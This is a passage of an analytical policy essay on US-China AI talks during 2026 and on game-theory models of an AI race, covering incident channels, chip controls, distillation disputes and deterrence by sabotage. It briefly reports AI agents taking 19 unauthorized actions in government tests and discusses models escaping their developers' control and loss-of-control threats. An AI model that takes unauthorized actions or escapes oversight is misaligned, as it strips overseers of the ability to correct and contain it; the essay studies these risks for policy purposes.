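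The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it is barely defined. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for it or what notice each side owes the other. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, raises the same questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It calls on the governments to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when one side fails to report.

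The answers would matter in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. A rule about models that escape their developer's control would have required the United States to tell China about the attack, but a rule about incidents that cross borders might not have, because the target was an American platform.

As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement was one page long and describes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

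In Beijing, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had given up its broad approach to AI governance for the narrower American focus on safety and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). He added that talking to the United States about AI was part of building a stable relationship between equals, according to a fuller report (新華社, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

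### November 2026

The September talks were too rushed to cover details. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that the two governments had mostly stated their attitudes and concerns, and planned to take up specific problems in November. On October 8 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

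At a Brookings event that month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for two modest results from the November round: a regular, structured dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan considered both feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Around November 10, Bessent still said the countries were establishing the channel, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the November round had taken place.

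Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, cites only Bessent for the agreement.

Bessent's two phrases describe very different promises. A rule about *any* military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile-defense system firing at an incoming rocket, while a rule about *major* actions might cover only the start of a campaign. "Involved" could mean approving every strike or only giving the original order. Until the two governments publish a text, the promise is best read as extending Lima's principle to conventional war, again with no way to check compliance.

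| Step | Level | Put in writing | Described by one side only | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | 1 | No joint text | Each delegation's own account | Any further obligation |
| Lima, November 2024 | 2 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | "Control" |
| Busan, October 2025 | None | No known AI commitment | Nothing known | Not applicable |
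| Beijing, May 2026 | 1 | A dialogue between governments, in China's announcement | Bessent's protocol on non-state actors | Agenda, date and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | 1 | A dialogue and an incident channel, in matching texts | The agreement to say "super intelligence" | Which incidents count, and how fast to report them |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | 2 | No known text | Humans in military decisions | "Involved" and "major" |

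### How much political will there is

Both governments gave up little in taking these steps, none of which requires American or Chinese companies to change how they train, test or release models. The steps are good evidence that both leaders want to avoid an accidental crisis, but very weak evidence that either would give up something valuable. They are also weak evidence that a bigger agreement is impossible, because neither government seems to have rejected an offer from the other to limit frontier AI development.

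The speed of the change is more encouraging. In 2025 the American government didn't want an AI dialogue, and in 2026 the leaders took up the subject at three meetings in seven months. A single AI model seems to have been a large part of the reason. Chan thinks that even a limited official dialogue matters, because Chinese officials need approval from senior leaders before they can engage. But the same history shows how quickly a new administration can drop the subject, and nothing agreed since then would make that much harder.

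James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, citing the two countries' different perceptions of risk and the lack of data for such a negotiation. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

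### What Washington wants

Bessent argues that the United States should stay ahead and talk from strength. In May he said that the countries could discuss AI because "we are in the lead," and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance." He also wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and spread them to the rest of the world. In November he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, most of America's safety comes from its lead, and talks address the remaining risks. That leaves room for an incident channel but little room for pacing, which would require the United States to give up part of its lead.

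Trump has been more hostile to restrictions. When AI company leaders called for stricter rules in September, he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews. He agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel within weeks, so he is evidently willing to talk with Xi even though he opposes regulating American companies.

Congress does not divide neatly by party. After the Beijing summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks:

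- James Lankford, a Republican, supported them and hoped for "some kind of international agreement" on parameters.
- Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details.
- Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

Three senators are a tiny sample, and they were commenting on talks, not limits on AI. A formal treaty would need votes from two-thirds of the Senate, so doubts like Blumenthal's would matter more than they do now.

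### What Beijing wants

Xi set out China's position on July 17 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. His speech, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance," covered development, security, civilization and governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). He called for a people-centered approach and for developing AI "for the positive and for good." Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) adds that he wanted human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI.

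The language is general, but in practice it means that Beijing wants AI rules to come from bodies in which most countries have a seat, and to protect development as well as safety. It dislikes rules written by a group of American allies. When a reporter asked in November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). A commentary in the Communist Party's People's Daily had already warned in June against an "AI Iron Curtain", according to the SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper.

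Yuyuan Tantian was blunter on August 30, three weeks before the New York talks. Its post contained two principles, which Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) treats as conditions:

1. Before any substantive discussion, the United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.
2. All participants must jointly draw the line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition.

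Bloomberg notes that the account often signals official thinking, though a post is not a government commitment. The Chinese original, 玉渊谭天's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), mostly attacks Anthropic. It alleges that the company's coding tool monitors users and sends data without their consent. It also complains that Washington weakened an executive order on frontier models by cutting the government's pre-release access from 90 days to 30 and keeping participation voluntary.

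That complaint could be useful to a negotiator, despite its tone. If Beijing really objects that American companies face weak rules, equal audits on both sides would answer the objection and be a step to level 3. Beijing may instead be using the demand to set a condition that Washington won't meet. It isn't clear from the post which is true, and the September talks went ahead without any public sign that Washington had met the demand.

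Chinese reactions to pacing were mostly suspicious. Beijing Daily described Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Trump suspected that fear of AI was a trick to help China, while Chinese commentators suspected it was meant to help the United States. At least one of these suspicions is wrong, because the same slowdown can't put each country ahead of the other.

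Some of the distrust comes from engineers. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within six months to a year. Liu writes that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would continue, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." He wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu speaks only for himself, but many American engineers could have written the same things about AI's progress and the futility of slowing down.

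### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Part of the disagreement is about language. English distinguishes safety (avoiding accidents) from security (stopping attackers), but Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety organizations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides can therefore seem to use the same term but mean different things. CISS and Brookings thought the problem serious enough to publish three reports each on AI terminology.

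According to the same article, the two sides also disagree about what counts as a "major risk". Americans ask whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese side cares more about specific harms from AI in use. A Chinese standards committee divides the risks into those in the technology itself, those in its application and those that follow from its application. In unofficial talks, Americans have repeatedly asked whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people worry that AI might one day escape control and even control humans.

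When Chinese officials talk about control of AI, they mostly mean a standard that developers and regulators should maintain, along with privacy and honest information. The Foreign Ministry's wording, quoted in an article by CISS, includes making sure that AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and preventing its misuse. A commentary after the Washington summit, 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), says that AI must remain under human control and serve humans. When Xi met Trump in September, he stressed misuse and malicious use, which are things people do with AI.

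Chinese experts do discuss the possibility of a model acting on its own, though. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with 19 unauthorized actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in tests of agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to agree on which model behaviors count as serious loss of control, and says both would need to know immediately if a model escaped. Escape is a narrower concern than the takeover many Americans fear, but it is easier to write into a rule, because two governments that disagree about whether AI could end civilization can still agree that a model has left the computers it was supposed to stay on.

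### Chips and distillation

Export controls, the oldest obstacle, helped derail the Geneva talks, and negotiators have mostly avoided discussing them since. Greer said in September that controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda. Sun approved of this in May, telling AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*.

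The controls still affect the talks, although they aren't part of them. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. On June 12, Washington also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its most capable models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials worry Mythos could become a weapon against their country and ask why they can't use it for normal purposes. Americans who propose joint safety work have to explain why the US restricts China's access to the chips and models.

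Accusations of distillation have made this worse. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a developer copy some of a rival's abilities without paying for all the original research. In a memorandum this spring, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. After the strong Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry condemned such proposals as double standards and "AI hegemonism", as CISS recounts.

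China has taken measures too. A national vulnerability database listed a flaw in Claude as a deliberate backdoor, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model. CISS warns that such measures could escalate and wreck the dialogue. They also create a problem for levels 3 and above, because shared testing requires each side to tell the other how its models behave, and an American company that believes a Chinese rival is copying its model will want to reveal as little as possible.

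The two countries could still use both disputes in bargaining. According to Fudan's researchers, Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the full amount, about 750,000 chips, would add more than a third to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China. The United States could release such licenses in stages as China accepted tests or limits. China could in turn act against companies that use fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

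The Carnegie Endowment calls this kind of deal "chips for safety" and argues that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. One difficulty is that a promise to develop AI more safely is much harder to check than a delivery of chips. Sun also thinks a grand bargain is premature and prefers to handle issues separately, on a reciprocal basis.

The chips may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. The rules Washington issued in January give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the approved chips by late May, and in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. If that share keeps rising, the longer the United States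 waits, the less it will have to offer in a trade.

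## Whether each country would gain from an agreement

A government will keep to limits on AI only if it expects to do better under them than by racing. That depends partly on what the other government does, so researchers have mostly studied the question with game theory, which models such choices. The models are crude, and nobody knows the right numbers to put into them, but they help researchers identify which beliefs would make an agreement attractive or hopeless.

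### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. If the AI race works like this, the United States and China would both prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, but each would do even better by racing while the other slowed down. Each would therefore have little reason to trust the other's promise to slow down without some way to enforce it.

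In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter should go after the stag when expecting help and after a rabbit otherwise. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable, because neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. If the AI race works like this, neither country wants to cheat a partner that is holding back, and the difficulty is being sure that the partner is doing so.

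People in the AI industry mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to both labs and countries, since any that slowed down alone would risk defeat.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that each government values the possible results as follows:

- winning the race safely: 1
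- sharing the benefits of AI under mutual restraint: 0.7
- losing to a rival whose AI stays under control: 0.3
- catastrophe: 0

In this example, mutual restraint still carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, because slower development can also go wrong. If one or both countries race, the risk is *r*. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The example treats the two countries alike, although the United States is ahead.

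| What the countries do | Expected value to the first country | If *r* is 20% | If *r* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.7 × 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| It races and the other holds back | 1 × (1 − *r*) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0.3 × (1 − *r*) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Both race | 0.65 × (1 − *r*) | 0.52 | 0.325 |

If racing carries a 20 percent risk, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose rival holds back gets 0.80 by racing and only 0.665 by holding back too. At a 50 percent risk it is a stag hunt, because racing against a restrained rival yields only 0.50. Holding back is the best response to a restrained rival when the risk from racing, *r*, is at least 0.335, the point at which 1 − *r* equals 0.7 × 0.95. The two governments could therefore agree on every fact about chips, armies and money and still have different incentives, if one put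 the risk from racing at 20 percent and the other at 50.

If one country races, the other does best by racing too, at any risk of catastrophe below 100 percent, because 0.65 is more than 0.3. If the rival's AI escapes control, the catastrophe reaches both countries, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without protecting itself. Even a government that thought the race was close to suicidal would still join it if it was sure the other would race anyway.

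This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If one country racing alone creates a 40 percent risk, the other does better to hold back when joining the race would raise the risk above about 72 percent. That is a big increase, but a race between two countries is probably more dangerous than one country hurrying alone, since the leader would have less time for safety.

In the basic example, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back before it is worth doing the same. The necessary confidence falls as racing looks more dangerous:

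| Risk from racing | Confidence needed that the other will hold back |
|---|---|
| 35% | 94% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 80% | 13% |

So a shared fear of catastrophe is not enough for an agreement if the risk is only just above the threshold. If the risk were 35 percent, each government would need to be almost certain that the other would comply, while at 80 percent a fairly weak assurance would be enough.

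### How bad a catastrophe has to look

A threshold of one in three is higher than the risk many worried people expect. Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post that works through a similar model. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is, with both measured from the result of mutual restraint. In the worked example, catastrophe is about twice as bad as winning is good. The post shows that if it is nine times as bad, a 10 percent risk is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough.

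The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." That is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to lose to a rival that had secretly built an aligned system. The value of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a country facing a restrained rival doesn't expect to lose whether it races or holds back. It does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. If losing were as bad as catastrophe in the worked example, with a value of 0, the threshold would still be 33.5 percent, but the confidence needed at a 50 percent risk would rise from 51 to 60 percent.

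Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a condition that allows for a cautious country sometimes winning anyway. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks.) Let *A* be the value of getting there first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the cautious country's chance of beating a hasty rival, and *c* the cost to both countries of the extra danger from haste. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

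(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, much like the stag hunt, if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country expects to gain by speeding up while its rival stays cautious. If first place is worth 10, second place 2, and a cautious country would win 20 percent of the time, that gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Both governments would then have to put the shared cost above 2.4 before restraint could be stable. Anything that makes second place less frightening, such as a credible promise to share medicines and other benefits, lowers this figure.

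In another model, holding back can be the best choice even against a racer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a system built by a racing country has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give the following thresholds, expressed as multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Assumptions | Cost of catastrophe at which a country holds back if its rival does | Cost at which it holds back even if its rival races |
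|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who will win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both countries race below the lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, each would stop if it could trust the other to stop too, and above the higher one, each would stop regardless of what the other did. Uncertainty helps because a country that isn't sure it would win a sprint has less reason to start one.

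The model probably makes restraint look more attractive than it is. In the model, a country that "pauses" still has some chance of building superintelligence first, and would do so without risk, so pausing resembles slow, perfectly safe development more than a ban. Two of the paper's writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, 8.9 is not extreme if the catastrophe is human extinction.

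If sharing were worth only 0.6 in the worked example, an agreement on mutual restraint would not help when the risk was below about 12 percent, because both countries would prefer a mutual race. Neither would be mistaken given its own values, and diplomats could negotiate only the terms of competition.

### Teams that skimp on safety

So far each country has had only two choices, but in practice developers can cut safety work by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

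In the model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone and a team's own success is worth 1. The value of a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own level alone. We can imagine the teams reaching these levels gradually, each cutting safety slightly because the others just did.

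Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. If capability varies between 0 and 2, so that skill can matter more than cutting corners, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
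| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more teams.

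The surprising result concerns information. When every team knows how strong the others are, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the team in second place could overtake it by cutting corners. A team that knows nothing, not even its own strength, can't tell whether a gamble would make the difference. (When enmity is low and skill counts for little, public information can be safer than private information, so the result has exceptions too.)

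The harmful information in the model is how close the rival is, which a spy would want to know but a treaty inspector would not need. A country that learned only that its rival was obeying the rules would have less reason to hurry. But an inspector inside a laboratory would probably learn both whether the rival was complying and how close it was. The American and Chinese developers are already near the public end of the scale, since outsiders estimate the gap between their AI systems in months.

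The model also gives teams no option to decide against building the AI, and they play the game only once. It therefore explains why racers become careless better than whether countries would agree not to race. The paper's suggestions for reducing enmity, which are building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, seem more directly useful. In the table, halving the enmity cuts the risk by almost half.

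### The argument that nobody wins

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence think that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both claims for the sake of argument and says that they make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

1. **War.** If American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.
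2. **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's military would be the worst possible system to lose control of. To give a decisive advantage it would also have to improve very suddenly, since a rival could match slow progress, and a sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control.
3. **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government. An American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

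They consider three ways a country might race without provoking a war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but the enormous data centers would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. The American lead is also worth little if China can steal the research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

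They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their optimism depends on these payoffs. In the worked example, where mutual restraint is worth less, a country can need to be over 90 percent confident that the other will hold back.

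Katzke and Futerman also give a good example of how their own hopes could fail. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of the worst result, compared with 20 percent for waiting, so a government that cares only about survival should build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would make waiting the better choice.

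Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a case that relies less on trust. He calls the contest a suicide race and argues that each country should stay out of it out of self-interest. In his view, the American government or the Chinese Communist Party would lose power if it let one of its own companies build an AI that nobody could control. Each should therefore forbid such an AI at home, whatever the other does. Both would then want to stop everyone else from building one, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

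Tegmark's argument works if superintelligence would almost certainly escape control. In the worked example, at a 99 percent risk, if the other country races, racing is worth 0.0065 and holding back is worth 0.003, a gap so small that almost any drawback of racing, or any danger from a second racer, would make holding back the better choice. At a 20 percent risk the argument fails, and a government that expects alignment to succeed has no reason to accept it. Tegmark thinks leaders would see the danger if not for what he regards as a disinformation campaign claiming that researchers will learn to control such systems in time. Some people do have money at stake, but many researchers sincerely disagree about how hard control will be.

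### Leaders who see different payoffs

The objection to all of this, made in *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), is that the promised rewards of winning don't have to be real to drive a race, as long as presidents believe in them. The post contrasts AI with overfishing, where the fish visibly run out and the reward for cheating shrinks. A lead in AI doesn't shrink with use, and an alignment failure may be invisible to the other country until it is too late. The post therefore predicts that the race will remain a prisoner's dilemma unless evidence changes what leaders believe.

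There is plenty of reason to doubt that they now believe *r* is high. Trump has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe and has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and expect that policymakers without experience of superintelligence will tend to treat it as science fiction. In the worked example, a leader who puts the risk at 5 percent gets 0.95 by racing against a restrained rival and 0.665 by holding back, which makes racing very tempting.

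Other leaders might believe in the risk and take it anyway. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a government could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than nuclear war. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, so an American president who slowed AI down might also be blamed for a crash long before anyone could tell that a disaster had been avoided. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may personally have much more to gain from haste than the country does.

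These motives may be weaker in Beijing than Americans assume. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of such a race. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it loosened controls on chips that China could use. But the evidence on China is mixed, because Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, and the government could adopt a company's plan if it decides that the plan matters.

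The two leaders' beliefs about the risk also have to match. If Washington put the risk from racing at 50 percent and Beijing put it at 10 percent, Washington would hold back only if Beijing did, but Beijing would race either way. Knowing this, Washington would race too. Convincing one government of the danger therefore does little good if the other remains unconvinced and faces no penalty for cheating.

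Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving toward restraint. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence predates the second Trump administration's early hostility to the subject, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. But judging by the US government's response to Claude Mythos, beliefs about *r* can shift within months when officials see a model do something alarming. A convincing success in alignment could shift them the other way.

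### When cheating pays

If both governments sign a deal that limits frontier development, each will wonder about breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking the agreement to gain a decisive lead. A country would benefit from breakout if it could gain that lead before the other noticed, decided what to do and caught up.

For example, suppose a secret project needs 12 months to get a decisive lead. If the other country takes four months to notice, two to debate its response and three to restart its own program, it has responded after nine months. The cheater has then gained little and made its rival hostile. But if AI speeds up research so that the project needs only six months, inspections and political debate at the same pace are too slow. This is the main reason Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is pessimistic about arms control. He wrote in 2024 that "breakout" would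 be too easy around superintelligence and that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable.

The earlier payoffs show how much detection could achieve. Suppose that a cheater who escapes notice wins the race, while a cheater caught in time finds itself in an even race with the other country. Cheating then pays less than compliance if the chance of timely detection is high enough:

| Risk from racing | Chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating |
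|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 33.5% or more | None, if each side trusts the other to comply |

At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement can still hold if each country has roughly an even chance of catching the other cheating in time. So even leaders who consider catastrophe fairly unlikely could keep a deal if it can be verified.

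Detection deters cheating much less if the cheater has a head start when it is caught. At the same 20 percent risk, if a cheater would still win 70 percent of the time after discovery, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 48 to 80 percent. If it would win more than about 76 percent of the time, even certain detection would not deter it, so inspectors have to discover cheating before the lead grows that large.

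Setting limits well below the dangerous level would give a country more time to respond if its rival cheated, because a rival starting from old, weak models has much further to go than one that stopped a few weeks short of superintelligence. The draft ban by researchers at MIRI has this advantage over a late pause, although it would require much more of countries. An incident channel or a promise about nuclear launches needs far less protection against cheating, because a country gains almost no lead in AI by breaking it.

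Countries can also have reason to keep a deal if they face the same choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues study a version in which the two countries choose in each round until one of them develops AGI, and each threatens to speed up permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the countries then expect many more rounds of ordinary benefits from cooperating. It becomes less effective as AGI looks closer, since a country that speeds up and wins may never face the punishment. If both countries know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

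On this account, signing early is better, while both countries still have something to lose from a long period of hostility. Risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, might also help. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds that adding them to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

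### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the two countries might restrain each other without any agreement. It describes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers.

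The argument is that a rival has a motive to sabotage the project however it turns out. If the country loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Each government knows its rivals have this motive, so none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. They cite Cold War precedents: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

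If they are right, deterrence removes the incentive to race alone. In the worked example, a country that races alone gets the full prize. Under MAIM, its data center would be ruined and it might face a war, so racing would no longer be worthwhile even for a leader who thinks AI is perfectly safe. This gives deterrence an advantage over arguments that depend on persuading leaders about *r*.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program. Bombing would be more reliable, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. A leader who regards superintelligence as science fiction would be even less likely to risk war, so MAIM depends on what leaders believe about AI, though more about its power than its danger. Rendall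 and colleagues allow that this could change if one side's systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, objects that the threat could itself cause a war. It becomes more dangerous as defenses improve. If both countries protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes remain as a credible threat, and a government would have to choose between accepting a rival's project and attacking a nuclear power. (Both of its writers also worked on the paper with Rendall, so these are not independent criticisms.)

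There is also no obvious line for a country to cross. A training run for a better chatbot may look just like one for superintelligence, whereas a missile in Cuba is easy to recognize. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government could therefore attack too early or wait too long. It could also mistake an accident for an attack. If a training run failed in Shanghai during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials might well suspect American sabotage.

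American companies have publicly described their progress toward automated AI research, which is evidence against the claim that fear of sabotage already restrains them. The deterrent might appear later, when more officials take superintelligence seriously. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals. Those measures would require much of the cooperation and inspection that a treaty would, and each government would admit inspectors to sites it expected the other side to target.

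## The objection that AI arms control is too hard

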